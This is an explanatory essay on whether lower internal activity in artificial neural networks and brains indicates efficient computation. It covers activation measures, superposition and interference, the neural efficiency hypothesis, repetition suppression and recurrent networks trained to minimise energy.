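# Whether decreasing internal activity signals efficient computation in neural networks

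## What does it mean for a network's internal activity to fall?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by computing many intermediate numbers, which are its internal activity. Activity can fall in several senses. The numbers can shrink towards zero, fewer of them can differ from zero, or they can become less correlated. Researchers often take such a fall as a sign of efficiency, meaning that the network does the same task with fewer resources. This idea began with the study of brains. But activity also falls when a network loses something the task requires, and it can fall without any effect. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how networks hold information and exactly what decreased.

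### Units, layers and the residual stream

A unit holds one number for a given input, called its activation. Each unit multiplies the activations of the previous layer of units by a set of weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function is ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Most current language models use smoother variants, GELU and SiLU, which produce many values close to zero but hardly any exact zeros. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" only for a value that has just come out of such a function, and "unit" or "dimension" for the rest.

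A layer's activations, listed in order, form a vector. A vector with d entries is an arrow in d-dimensional space, with a length and a direction. Most of what follows depends on distinguishing the two.

A recurrent network applies the same layer again and again and feeds its state back in each time, so its activity unfolds over steps. A transformer, the design behind language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and MLP layers transform each token's vector on its own. Neither replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it:

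state after the layer = state before the layer + attention output + MLP output

This running sum is the residual stream. Since every component works by addition, the stream can get shorter only when a component adds a vector that points partly against what is already there. (In practice the stream usually grows from layer to layer.)

Before a component reads the stream, the model normalises it. The older method, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean μ of the entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale γ and shift β to each entry:

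LayerNorm(z) = γ · (z − μ) / σ + β

RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, leaves out the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries. If every entry of z doubles, the output of either method stays the same, so the component receives the state's direction but not its length. Length still matters when the component adds its output to the unnormalised stream, because the same output is twice as large relative to a stream half as long.

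### Measures of activity

The activation norm is the length of the vector:

‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²)

When a whole activation vector shrinks, the average absolute value of its entries shrinks in proportion. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses that average as a supplementary sign of sparsity, but only within one model, layer and token position, where norms are roughly alike.

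Activation sparsity is the share of units at or near zero:

sparsity(h) = (number of entries with |hᵢ| ≤ ε) / d

On this measure, lower activity gives a higher number. Rescaling the whole vector doesn't change that number when ε = 0, but it can with a fixed threshold such as 0.01, because shrinking the vector pushes more entries below the threshold even though their relative sizes stay the same. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by using a relative threshold. They keep the largest entries that together make up a fraction p of the summed absolute values, set the rest to zero, and count the zeros. Unlike a simple count of small values, their "critical sparsity" depends on task performance. It is the highest share of zeros at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original performance.

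Top-k energy is a measure of concentration:

Top-k energy(h) = (sum of hᵢ² over the largest k% of entries) / (sum of hᵢ² over all entries)

The Top-10% energy of a vector is 0.10 if its 100 entries are all equal, and 1 if only one entry is nonzero. Jin and colleagues point out that this ratio does not change when every entry shrinks by the same factor. A vector can therefore get longer and more concentrated at the same time, and whether its activity has risen or fallen depends on the measure used.

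Effective rank usually describes a collection of vectors, one per input or per token, stacked as the rows of a matrix. The singular values σⱼ of the matrix record how large the collection is along each of a set of perpendicular axes. Dividing each by their sum gives proportions pⱼ, and then:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pⱼ log pⱼ)

Two axes with equal singular values give an effective rank of 2. If the values are 9 and 1, it drops to about 1.38. Dividing the singular values by their sum also removes overall scale from this measure. Jin and colleagues also apply the formula to a single vector, using hᵢ² / Σh² as the proportions and dividing the result by d. That version measures concentration within one state, so "effective rank" may refer to different quantities in different papers.

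Papers may also disagree about whether a lower effective rank is good, which the formula itself does not determine. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) treats a lower effective rank as better noise reduction, while *Predict and Reconstruct* (2026) treats it as a less rich representation. Szatkowski and colleagues found that larger models have a lower effective rank relative to their width, and interpreted this as redundancy that could be removed.

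Pairwise correlation is how closely two units vary together, divided by how much each varies alone, so it too is unaffected by overall scale. Neuroscientists call it noise correlation when the variation comes from repeated presentations of the same input.

Coupling has no standard formula, and only some definitions of it depend on scale. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) intervene on components and measure the effect on attention heads and on the state in later layers, which they call influence. They measure the effect on the answer separately. In five open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, changing the task redistributed influence among the same components. A drop in one head's coupling may therefore mean only that the task has changed.

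### Which two states are compared

A fall is a difference between two measurements, and studies differ in which two they take.

Some comparisons follow the same network through training. Jin and colleagues trained a small transformer on artificial facts and found that its Top-5% energy, a measure of concentration, rose from about 0.275 to a peak of about 0.318 near step 1,300, then fell to 0.278 by step 5,000, while accuracy held at around 75%. Others keep the trained network fixed and compare inputs. In the same paper, the final state of the language model Qwen2.5-7B became more concentrated as mathematics problems got harder. A fall in concentration during training therefore does not imply a fall on harder problems.

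A third comparison is between layers. Jin and colleagues compared inputs of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens and found that concentration differed little in the middle layers but clearly in the last layers. If they had measured only the middle layers, they would have reported that context length hardly affects concentration.

Activity can also change over time within one input, from step to step in a recurrent network or from token to token in a language model's response. *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning* (2025) stacks the states of all the tokens in one response and computes the effective rank of the stack. A low value means the states stayed within a few directions throughout the response. The value cannot exceed the number of tokens, so a short response has a lower ceiling than a long one, regardless of content.

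### Features, superposition and interference

None of these measures depends on what the activity represents. To describe that, researchers use the idea of a feature, which is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or mentioning a dog. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the idea its present form but admitted that they had no definition they were confident about. In their working picture, each feature has a direction in activation space, and the state is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

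A space of d dimensions can contain at most d mutually perpendicular directions. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. With five features and two dimensions, a network stored only the two most important features, at right angles, when the features were often present. When the features were rare, it stored more of them in overlapping directions that were not all perpendicular, which is called superposition. Superposition helps when features are rare because two overlapping features seldom appear together, and a ReLU with a negative bias can filter out small errors.

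The cost is interference. To read how strongly a feature is present, a later component multiplies the state entry by entry with a readout direction and adds up the products. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, split the result into three parts:

reading = signal from the wanted feature + cross-talk from other active features + residual noise

Cross-talk, or interference, grows with the strength of the other features and with the overlap between their directions and the readout. Some overlap is unavoidable when there are more features than dimensions. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, with n larger than m, the squared overlaps add up to at least n(n − m)/m, which is 7.5 for five features in two dimensions. According to *The Ball and the Box* (2026), when k features are active in d dimensions, the interference on a single reading is of order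 √(k/d). A hundred active features in 10,000 dimensions give about 0.1, and 25 give about 0.05. Fewer active features therefore mean less interference, which is the most direct reason to think that less activity could mean better computation.

Large trained networks are less tidy than the toy models. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes (small separate predictors) on the neurons of seven language models. In early layers, they found many neurons that each respond to a mixture of unrelated phrases, so a term like "social security" can be identified only from a combination of neurons. In middle layers, they found neurons that seem dedicated to one thing, such as whether the text is Python code. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed that a model's features can be described as sparsely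 with its MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoders, which are networks built to separate features. So a silent neuron sometimes means that one particular feature is absent, but in other cases it means little.

### Four readings of a fall

Suppressed interference is the explanation closest to efficiency. The network reduces a signal that was disturbing the one it needs, which lowers total activity and makes the needed signal easier to read. There is a theoretical reason to expect this. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) starts from the premise that every active feature causes small false activations along the others, so a network computing in superposition has to correct errors as it computes, which requires treating feature directions differently from other directions.

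A fall in activity can also reflect lost information. Two inputs that used to produce different states now produce the same one, and no readout of that state can tell them apart. Shi and colleagues give a minimal example in which two features share a single unit. The first feature pushes the unit's activation to +1 and the second pushes it to −1. When both are present, they cancel and activity falls to its minimum of 0, the same as when neither is present. An earlier layer may still hold the lost information.

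Hidden information looks much like lost information from outside. The output or the measurement falls while the state still carries the information, which may be below a threshold or in a form that the chosen probe cannot detect. In the two-feature unit, for example, the best linear probe accounts for only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A pair of ReLU readouts, one for positive and one for negative values, accounts for about 95% when each feature is present 5% of the time. A poor result from a linear probe therefore does not show that information has been lost.

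A fall in internal activity may be only a change of scale, in which every value shrinks by the same factor and the next part of the network compensates. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) took a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, and divided one of its outputs by 17. The output separated inputs with a given feature from those without it exactly as well as before.

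An example with two features shows how little the norm helps distinguish these readings. The target feature has direction t = (1, 0) and a distractor has direction d = (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. The input contains 3 units of target and 2 of distractor, so the state is 3t + 2d = (4.2, 1.6). A later component reads the target along t.

| State | Norm | Reading along t | Target actually in the state |
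|---|---|---|---|
| 3t + 2d, the starting point | 4.49 | 4.2 | 3 |
| 3t + 0.2d, distractor cut | 3.12 | 3.12 | 3 |
| 1.5t + d, everything halved | 2.25 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 2d, target removed | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0 |

The reading starts at 4.2 when it should be 3, and the extra 1.2 is interference. Cutting the distractor's activity to a tenth reduces the error to 0.12, so this fall in activity makes the reading more accurate.

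Halving the state leaves the error at 40% of the signal. If the next step normalises the state, the halving has no effect, because the direction is unchanged. If the next step instead adds noise of a fixed size, say 0.5, the halving does harm, because the target signal drops from six times the noise to three times.

Removing the target leaves a reading of 1.2, all of it from interference. The resulting state is identical to that of an input that never contained the target, so no readout can recover the target. Yet this state has the lowest norm of the four in the table, so someone who ranked them by norm would call it the most efficient.

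Information can be hidden without any change in the state. Suppose the component passes on only what exceeds a threshold of 5. It then outputs zero at the starting point, although the state still has its norm of 4.49 and all of its target. Lowering the threshold restores the signal.

Concentration is also an unreliable basis for the comparison, because it depends on how the features line up with the axes. When the target lies along an axis, cutting the distractor raises the share of squared length in the larger entry from 0.87 to nearly 1. Turning both directions by 45 degrees changes no norm and no reading (the readout turns with them), but the same cut then lowers the share from 0.83 to 0.55. In the residual stream, there is no reason for features to line up with the axes, so a change in concentration is hard to interpret without knowing where the features lie.

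Interference also depends on the readout. A component that read along (1, −0.75) would get exactly 3 from the starting state with no fall in activity, because that direction is perpendicular to the distractor, but it would amplify noise by a quarter. When there are more features than dimensions, no single set of linear readouts can avoid interference for every feature at once. Suppressing the distractor is then one of the remaining ways to reduce interference.

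### A comparison of six language models

A badly chosen measure can make even the first step go wrong, as it did in *Neural Activation Patterns Across Language Model Architectures* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, May 2026). Moghadasi and Ghaderi ran BERT, GPT-2, Phi-1 and three other models on twelve kinds of task, from factual questions to logic puzzles, with two prompts per task and model. They describe one of their measures, "final activation", as the mean magnitude of the last layer's activations, but their formula averages the signed values.

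Positive and negative entries cancel in such an average. The vector (5, −5) averages 0 and has a norm of 7.07, while (0.1, 0.1) averages 0.1 and has a norm of 0.14. The published value for BLOOM-560M is −1.836, and a magnitude cannot be negative. Phi-1's value is 0.0009, which Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe as remarkably low intensity and a sign of "architectural optimization success". But a value near zero shows only that the positive and negative entries balance, and the activations themselves could be large or small. LayerNorm creates this balance by subtracting the mean, and only its learned scale and shift can then move the average away from zero.

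Moghadasi and Ghaderi's sparsity measure has a different weakness. It is the largest share of activations within 0.01 of zero found in any layer. StableLM-3B scored 0.616, and they suggest from this that selective activation might reduce computational overhead by up to 60%. But the threshold is fixed, so a model whose activations are generally small will score high whatever its pattern of activity. The highest-scoring layer may also not be typical of the rest. Unlike Szatkowski and colleagues, they did not set the small values to zero and check whether the model's answers held up.

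The six models also differ in size, design and training, so a difference between two of them could come from any of these. Moghadasi and Ghaderi list among their limitations that they used few prompts and measured activations rather than performance. Their figures therefore don't show whether the models answered correctly.

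## Why is lower brain activity read as efficiency?

Neurons signal by firing brief electrical pulses called spikes. These use enough energy that perhaps fewer than 1% of the neurons in the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, can be substantially active at once.

### Efficient coding

In 1961 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that sensory neurons use as few spikes as possible to transmit a given signal. Neighbouring points in a natural image usually have similar brightness, so a code with a separate signal for every point would repeat much of the same information. A code without this redundancy needs fewer spikes to transmit the same image.

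Some recordings fit the proposal. In 2000, William Vinje and Jack Gallant recorded neurons in the primary visual cortex of awake macaques as the animals viewed patches of natural images. The patches were one to four times as wide as the area of the visual field to which a neuron responds directly. Responses became sparser as the patches grew larger, and pairs of neurons responded more independently of each other.

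Barlow's efficiency compares the signal transmitted with the number of spikes used to transmit it, so a drop in spikes counts as efficient only if the signal is still transmitted. Studies of whole brains can rarely measure the signal, so they use task performance instead.

### The neural efficiency hypothesis

In 1988, Richard Haier and colleagues used positron emission tomography (PET) to measure how much glucose people's brains consumed during Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract reasoning. The brains of people with higher scores consumed less. *The Brain as a Distributed Intelligent Processing System* quotes the researchers' suggestion that good performers may use fewer circuits or fewer neurons, while poor performers may also use some that are inessential or even harmful to the task. The finding led to the neural efficiency hypothesis, which holds that more intelligent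 people show lower brain activation during cognitive tasks.

The evidence only partly supports the hypothesis. The review *Intelligence and neural efficiency* (2009) reports that most early studies confirmed it, but later ones contradicted it or found that the result depended on factors such as sex, task type and complexity. *The influence of transcranial alternating current stimulation (tACS) on fluid intelligence* describes the effect as limited to tasks of low or moderate difficulty. On very difficult tasks, highly able people may show more activation than others.

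*Neural efficiency as a function of task demands* (2014) reports that more intelligent people had lower brain activity when everyone worked on tasks of the same difficulty, but that people with higher and lower IQs had similar activity when the difficulty matched each person's ability. Lower activity may therefore mean only that the task was easy for that person. The evidence is fairly weak, because the group differences passed a liberal statistical threshold but would have failed a conservative one.

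In a much larger sample, people who performed better mostly had higher brain activity. *Nonlinear shift along the sensorimotor-association-axis in brain responses to task performance* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed scans of just over 1,000 young adults who had to say whether each picture matched the one two places earlier. It combined speed and accuracy into one score and divided the cortex into 360 regions. Activity varied with the score in 91 regions when the pictures showed faces and in 101 when they showed places, and most of these regions were more active in higher scorers. With faces, some regions involved in executive control were most active at intermediate scores. Yuan and colleagues attribute the best performers' lower activity in these regions to greater automaticity, in line with the efficiency hypothesis. The task measures working memory, not intelligence, so the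 study does not test the hypothesis directly. But average accuracy was about 90%, which suggests that the task was easy enough for the predicted effect to appear.

Findings on practice are also mixed. *The Effects of Cognitive Training on Brain Network Activity and Connectivity*, a review of training in ageing and neurodegenerative disease, lists three studies in which task-related activity fell after training and five in which it rose. *Application of Electroencephalography (EEG) in Combat Sports* reports that elite karate and fencing athletes show weaker brain responses during tasks, as the hypothesis predicts. But the 23 studies it covers also include signs of cumulative brain injury, so a weak response in such athletes could have more than one cause.

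Any saving would also be small compared with the brain's total energy use. Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025) reports an analysis by the neuroscientist Sharna Jamadar in which a brain performing a task used just 5% more energy than a resting one.

### Repetition suppression

Comparisons between people leave many differences uncontrolled. Repetition experiments control for more of them by presenting the same stimulus to the same person more than once. The neural response to a repeated stimulus is usually smaller than the response to a new one (repetition suppression), and people identify the repeated stimulus faster (repetition priming). Priming can last for months or even years, and people with amnesia largely retain it.

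The combination is puzzling because one might expect a weaker response to make behaviour worse. The proposed explanations differ on what happens to neurons that are well tuned to the stimulus (those that respond strongly and selectively to it) and to neurons that are poorly tuned.

| Mechanism | Well-tuned units | Poorly tuned units | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Respond less, and lose the most because they fired the most | Lose less | No reason for earlier responses |
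| Sharpening | Keep their firing rate | Lose the most | Later regions respond sooner because they receive less competing activity |
| Facilitation | Respond for a shorter time | No separate prediction | Responses start, peak and end earlier |
| Synchronisation | Fire fewer spikes, but more nearly together | No separate prediction | Signals reach later regions sooner |
| Predictive coding | Error units respond less, while units that hold the prediction can stay active | No separate prediction | Responses can speed up when predictions are confident |

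Fatigue is the simplest of these accounts, but it doesn't explain why behaviour should improve. It also doesn't easily explain why suppression can be specific to one picture more than an hour after a person last saw it.

Sharpening resembles the suppression of interference in an artificial network. Suppose 10 well-tuned neurons fire 20 spikes per second each and 90 poorly tuned ones fire 5 each, for a total of 650. If sharpening halves the rate of the poorly tuned neurons, the total drops to 425 and the well-tuned neurons' share rises from 31% to 47%. If fatigue instead cuts every neuron's rate by 35%, the total drops by about the same amount, but the share stays at 31%. Facilitation can also reduce the total this much if every neuron keeps its rate but stops firing after 65% of the original time. A measurement of total spikes cannot distinguish these cases.

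A receiving neuron adds up signals that arrive close together in time, so ten spikes within a millisecond can make it fire when the same ten spread over a longer period would not. Synchronised neurons can therefore have the same effect with fewer spikes.

Auksztulewicz and Friston (2016), in *Repetition suppression and its contextual determinants in predictive coding*, set out the predictive coding account. In this account, some units hold expectations about the input and others signal the error in those expectations. In simplified form:

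error signal = precision × (input − prediction)

Precision is the estimated reliability of the error. With a precision of 1, an input of 10 and a prediction of 2 give an error signal of 8. If repetition improves the prediction to 9, the error signal falls to 1. The error units are then much less active, but the prediction still contains the information about the stimulus. Auksztulewicz and Friston describe a simulation in which an artificial songbird hears repeated chirps. New sounds produced larger errors than repeated ones. One component of the simulated response to a change, corresponding to a brain signal called the mismatch negativity, vanished after about two repetitions.

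### Two picture-naming experiments

*Enhanced inter-regional coupling of neural responses and repetition suppression provide separate contributions* (Gotts, Milleville and Martin, 2021) tested four of these accounts with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). fMRI measures the BOLD signal, a change in blood oxygen that follows neural activity over several seconds. Sixty people named pictures of objects in the scanner, 32 aloud and 28 silently while pressing a button. They had named some of the objects three times about half an hour earlier.

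The response to these old objects was weaker in the left frontal cortex, the anterior cingulate cortex and both fusiform gyri. People with more suppression in the left frontal cortex also showed more priming, with a correlation of 0.37.

To measure coupling, Gotts and colleagues calculated how closely the peak responses of two regions varied together across trials. They then fitted a model that estimates the direction of influence between regions. For the half of the objects that people initially named slowly, and which therefore showed the most priming, the right temporoparietal cortex influenced the anterior cingulate more strongly when the object was old. Activity in the anterior cingulate nevertheless fell.

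The coupling measure had a correlation of 0.33 with priming, which hardly changed after controlling for left frontal suppression. Suppression and coupling therefore contributed separately to priming, though each correlation accounts for little more than a tenth of the variation in priming between people. Repetition had no overall effect on coupling, because some connections weakened for the objects that showed less priming.

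Gotts and colleagues concluded that synchronisation fitted their data best. Predictive coding predicts more negative influences from higher regions, but they found none. The response patterns for different objects became less alike, as sharpening predicts, but most of that change disappeared once they accounted for weaker and noisier responses. The left fusiform response peaked about 0.6 seconds earlier for old objects, as facilitation predicts, but the shift was no greater for objects with more priming. The support for synchronisation is indirect, because correlations between slow blood responses on successive trials cannot show whether spikes coincide.

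*Repetition-related reductions in neural activity support improved behavior* (Gilmore, Claudino and colleagues, 2026) combined fMRI with EEG, which records electrical activity at the scalp millisecond by millisecond, to measure the timing of brain activity more precisely. Forty people named 100 pictures twice. About 75 minutes later, they named the same pictures again in the scanner, mixed with 100 new ones. They took 853 milliseconds on average for old pictures and 952 for new ones, with no significant difference in accuracy.

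The fMRI signal again fell in the same four regions. Gilmore and colleagues then used the EEG to estimate oscillatory power (the strength of rhythmic activity at a given frequency) in those regions. Old pictures produced more power than new ones from roughly 300 to 900 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and less power from roughly 1,100 milliseconds onwards. Total power over the trial did not differ significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. By this measure, activity mainly shifted earlier, although the slower fMRI measure showed a reduction.

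People with larger changes in power also showed more priming. In the left frontal cortex, suppression and priming had a correlation of −0.45 (negative because of how the researchers subtracted the conditions). This correlation shrank to −0.24 and was no longer significant after they accounted for early power in the gamma band (30 to 80 cycles per second). The link between power and priming remained after they accounted for suppression. The fall in the fMRI signal may therefore partly reflect the change in timing that accompanies faster naming. But with 40 people, a non-significant correlation doesn't rule out a separate contribution from suppression.

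A second experiment tested whether mouth movements could explain the result. Twenty-five people named pictures silently, and the early increase in power appeared again in all four regions. This time, power in the lower-frequency theta band correlated most clearly with priming, and no measure of power correlated significantly with fMRI suppression.

Gilmore and colleagues favour a combination of synchronisation and facilitation. They do not count their results as evidence against sharpening or predictive coding, because EEG cannot measure how firing is distributed across individual neurons and only weakly tests the direction of influence between regions.

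### A network trained on sentence comprehension

An artificial network lets researchers track both activity and connections during learning. *Neural responses decrease while performance increases with practice* reports a simulation based on a sentence-processing model that Mark St. John and James McClelland published in 1990. The simulation was designed to explain the N400, a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word. It modeled the N400 as the change that each word caused in the activation of the network's hidden layer, which lies between input and output.

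Over training, the simulated N400 first grew and then gradually shrank, matching how the N400 changes as people develop. Comprehension improved throughout, so the direction of the change in activity did not indicate whether the network was improving.

The researchers attribute the fall to growth in the connection weights between the hidden layer and the output. With larger weights, a smaller change in the hidden layer has the same effect on the output. They call this a shift of labour from activation to connection weights. For example, with one hidden unit and one output, a change of 4 multiplied by a weight of 0.5 gives 2, and so does a change of 1 multiplied by a weight of 2.

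Whether the shift saves anything depends on what is costly. On an ordinary digital computer, multiplying 1 by 2 takes as much work as multiplying 4 by 0.5. In a brain, fewer spikes would save energy, but a stronger connection also uses more energy each time a spike arrives. There can be a loss of accuracy as well. If the hidden unit has random noise of size 0.5, the larger weight raises the noise in the output from 0.25 to 1 while the signal stays at 2. (Networks trained with an explicit energy cost are a different case, because training then penalises the expense directly.)

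The simulated N400 also measures change in activity rather than its level. A hidden layer could remain highly active and still produce a small N400 if each new word changed its activity only slightly.

### Poldrack's objection

Poldrack (2014), in *Is "efficiency" a useful concept in cognitive neuroscience?*, argues that calling lower activation "efficient" only redescribes the data. His example, which he explains in *Improving the validity of brain-behavior associations*, is a Prius and a Porsche that drive the same route at the same speed, with the Prius using half as much fuel. The Prius's hybrid engine and energy-recovering brakes can explain the difference, but saying that the Prius is more efficient only restates that it used less fuel.

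Poldrack lists several differences that could produce lower activation in one group than in another. *Re-interpreting BOLD signal activation levels* (2014), a commentary on his article, goes through them with his examples:

- The groups perform different mental processes. A child with Tourette syndrome may be suppressing tics during the task, which adds activity that other children don't need.
- They do the same task by different computations. One group may read an invented word letter by letter, while another reads it by analogy with familiar words. Or one group may use a sparse code and the other a dense one.
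- They perform the same computation at different intensities, with neurons firing at 20 spikes per second in one group and 10 in the other, both for 100 milliseconds.
- They perform it at the same intensity for different lengths of time, such as 100 milliseconds in one group and 50 in the other.
- The neurons fire identically, but the energy used or the blood response differs.

Halving either the firing rate or the duration of firing halves the number of spikes, and fMRI alone cannot show which occurred. This is a serious problem for the neural efficiency hypothesis, because more intelligent people also tend to answer faster. *Investigating Neural Efficiency in the Visuo-Spatial Domain* points out that longer reaction times can raise the BOLD signal, so less activation may show only that a person finished sooner.

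Correcting for this afterwards is difficult. Poldrack presents simulations by Jeanette Mumford and colleagues in which age had no true relationship with the difference in activation between two conditions. A standard analysis still found one, with a test statistic of 2.7. Adding response time to the comparison between people raised the statistic to 7.2. It fell to a non-significant 0.6 only when the researchers included response time in the analysis of each person's scan.

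To avoid Poldrack's objection, a claim of efficiency would have to specify the performance that stays the same or improves, the resource the brain saves, and the change in computation that makes the saving possible. It should also predict something other than the fall in activity it is meant to explain. Haier's original suggestion could meet this standard. If poor performers use circuits that harm their performance, quieting those circuits should improve it.

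Fatigue explains why activity falls but not why performance holds up. Sharpening is a better explanation because it identifies the activity that the brain can do without, and it predicts that recordings of individual neurons will show the largest falls in poorly tuned ones. Synchronisation explains how each spike could have more effect, and it predicts that spike timing will become tighter as the number of spikes falls. Predictive coding is specific enough to test, and Gotts and colleagues found evidence against one of its predictions.

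Facilitation is a less complete explanation. A response that ends earlier can produce a weaker fMRI signal, as in Poldrack's example of different durations, but the explanation also needs to say why the response ends earlier. Otherwise it mainly describes faster processing. The sentence network provides both a mechanism and a measure of performance, but its estimate of the saving includes only hidden activation, not the resources that stronger weights require.

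Even for the better-specified mechanisms, the picture-naming experiments did not measure the energy saved. The BOLD signal reflects activity at the connections between neurons more closely than it reflects the number of spikes, and inhibitory connections contribute to it too. If inhibition silenced a region's poorly tuned neurons, the region could produce fewer spikes while the inhibition added to the BOLD signal.

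## What does a network cut when it is trained to use less energy?

In a simulated network, unlike in a brain, researchers can define what counts as energy use, train the network to reduce it, and then inspect every unit and connection to see what changed.

### Cancelling a predictable input

Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent networks on sequences of ten handwritten digits. The digits appeared in numerical order from a random starting point, with 0 following 9. The image after a 5 was therefore always a 6, but the handwriting varied. Each network had 784 units, one for each pixel, and computed three quantities at each step t:

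recurrent input: pₜ = W hₜ₋₁

preactivation: aₜ = pₜ + xₜ

output: hₜ = ReLU(aₜ)

Here xₜ is the image, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and W contains the weights between units. Training changed only W. Each pixel's connection to its unit was fixed, so training could not save energy by cutting off the image input.

The network was trained only to minimize its average absolute preactivation. Pixel values are never negative, so a unit that receives a bright pixel x has zero preactivation only if its recurrent input p equals −x. That inhibition has to come from units that were active one step earlier, before the image arrived. If a 6 follows a 5, for example, the weights must turn the activity left by the 5 into a negative image of the 6.

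Ten networks with different starting weights learned to do this. They don't inhibit the first digit in a sequence, because there is no earlier activity to produce inhibition. The inhibition for the second digit is blurry but already specific to the expected digit. With each further digit, the inhibition becomes sharper and the network uses less energy. The inhibition never matches the input exactly, because the network can't predict how a particular 6 will be written. Training cuts the predictable part of the input, and much of the remaining activity reflects the difference between the actual digit and a typical one.

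Ali and colleagues point out that reversing the sign of p turns the networks' objective into an ordinary prediction error, so it is not surprising that the networks learned to predict. How they make their predictions is less obvious, because the objective does not specify what each unit should do.

### Quieter networks that used more energy

Ali and colleagues also trained networks to minimise their outputs instead of their preactivations. The difference is easiest to see in a single unit whose pixel has a value of 0.8:

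| Recurrent input | Preactivation | Output | Penalty on output | Penalty on preactivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −5 | −4.2 | 0 | 0 | 4.2 |

An input of −5 silences the unit just as well as an input of −0.8, so a penalty on outputs does not discourage excessive inhibition. It also does not reward accurate prediction, because a recurrent input of −1 to every unit would silence them all for any image. The networks trained this way used broad, imprecise inhibition, which did not improve over the sequence.

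Excessive inhibition matters because sending signals between units also costs energy. Biologists commonly estimate that the mammalian cortex spends more on synaptic transmission, the passing of signals between neurons, than on spikes. Ali and colleagues therefore measured energy as:

energy = ⅓ × average output + ⅔ × average synaptic transmission

Transmission through a connection is the sending unit's output multiplied by the absolute value of the weight. An inhibitory input of −5 therefore requires a transmission of at least 5, however small the sending units' outputs are. A single unit with an output of 0.01 would need a weight of −500 to produce that input.

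The networks trained on outputs were substantially less active than those trained on preactivations, but their synaptic transmission was so much higher that they used more energy in total. For example, a network with an average output of 0.06 and average transmission of 0.3 would have an energy use of 0.22, while one with 0.03 and 0.9 would have an energy use of 0.61. The second network would be half as active but use nearly three times the energy, so someone who recorded only the outputs would wrongly pick it as the more efficient one. The result held when Ali and colleagues varied the weight on activity in the energy formula from zero to ten times its original value.

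A third group of networks had penalties on outputs and squared weights. Ali and colleagues tuned the weight penalty to bring total energy use as close as possible to that of the preactivation networks. Their energy use was competitive, but these networks still relied on broad inhibition. Low energy use therefore doesn't require precise prediction. The precision comes from the preactivation objective, which penalises inhibition that overshoots as much as inhibition that falls short.

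Penalties on activity and on weights can also push a network towards different behaviour. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) reports on networks trained to reproduce a signal recorded from the motor cortex of mice during a memory task. The networks' version of the signal decayed too quickly when the activity penalty dominated, and levelled off instead of decaying when the weight penalty dominated.

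### The units that stay active

Ali and colleagues looked in their trained networks for the prediction units and error units of predictive coding, using a separate test for each.

Training pushes every preactivation towards zero, so a unit that stays away from zero probably does something useful. For each unit and digit, Ali and colleagues took the median preactivation at the last step of the sequence and used the spread of the responses to calculate an interval around it. They labelled the unit a prediction unit if the interval excluded zero for at least one digit. They then replaced the second-to-last digit with one that broke the order, and labelled a unit an error unit if its average response differed reliably between normal and disrupted sequences.

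On average, a network had about 17 prediction units and 552 error units, and a few units met both criteria. The prediction units were mostly at the edges of the image, where pixels are nearly always black. When Ali and colleagues added spare units with no pixel input, the prediction units appeared among the spare units instead.

Ali and colleagues tested what the prediction units did by setting the units' activations to zero in the trained networks. Energy use still fell from the first digit to the second, but not after that. The inhibition stayed fixed on a blurry image resembling the median of all the digits, which is the best guess for a network that cannot keep track of its place in the sequence. Silencing the same number of other units had little effect. The activity of about 17 units therefore produced most of the later saving, and silencing them made the whole network use more energy.

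Prediction units cannot explain the initial saving, because it occurs after one step and a signal needs two steps to pass through a prediction unit and back. Ali and colleagues found that error units inhibit one another at first. This inhibition weakens over the sequence, while inhibition from prediction units grows and then levels off.

The main results held for colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, shown in a fixed order of categories such as aeroplanes, cars and birds. The networks in this test had 3,072 units, of which only about two on average were prediction units. Silencing the prediction units again stopped energy use from falling over the sequence.

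Jiang and Rao (2021), in *Predictive Coding Theories of Cortical Function*, explain that predictive coding requires only the error neurons to go quiet when a stimulus becomes predictable, because the others must keep generating the predictions. They call it a common misconception that all neurons must go quiet. A neuron that keeps firing during a predictable stimulus is therefore not evidence against the theory. Jiang and Rao cite a 2012 experiment in which Georg Keller and colleagues recorded from the visual cortex of mice running on a treadmill. The scene normally moved with the animal but sometimes froze briefly. About 13% of the neurons responded mainly to the freezes, and 24% responded mainly when the scene moved as expected.

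An average over all units can hide this division. In the digit networks, error units outnumbered prediction units by more than thirty to one, so average activity could fall steeply while the prediction units stayed active.

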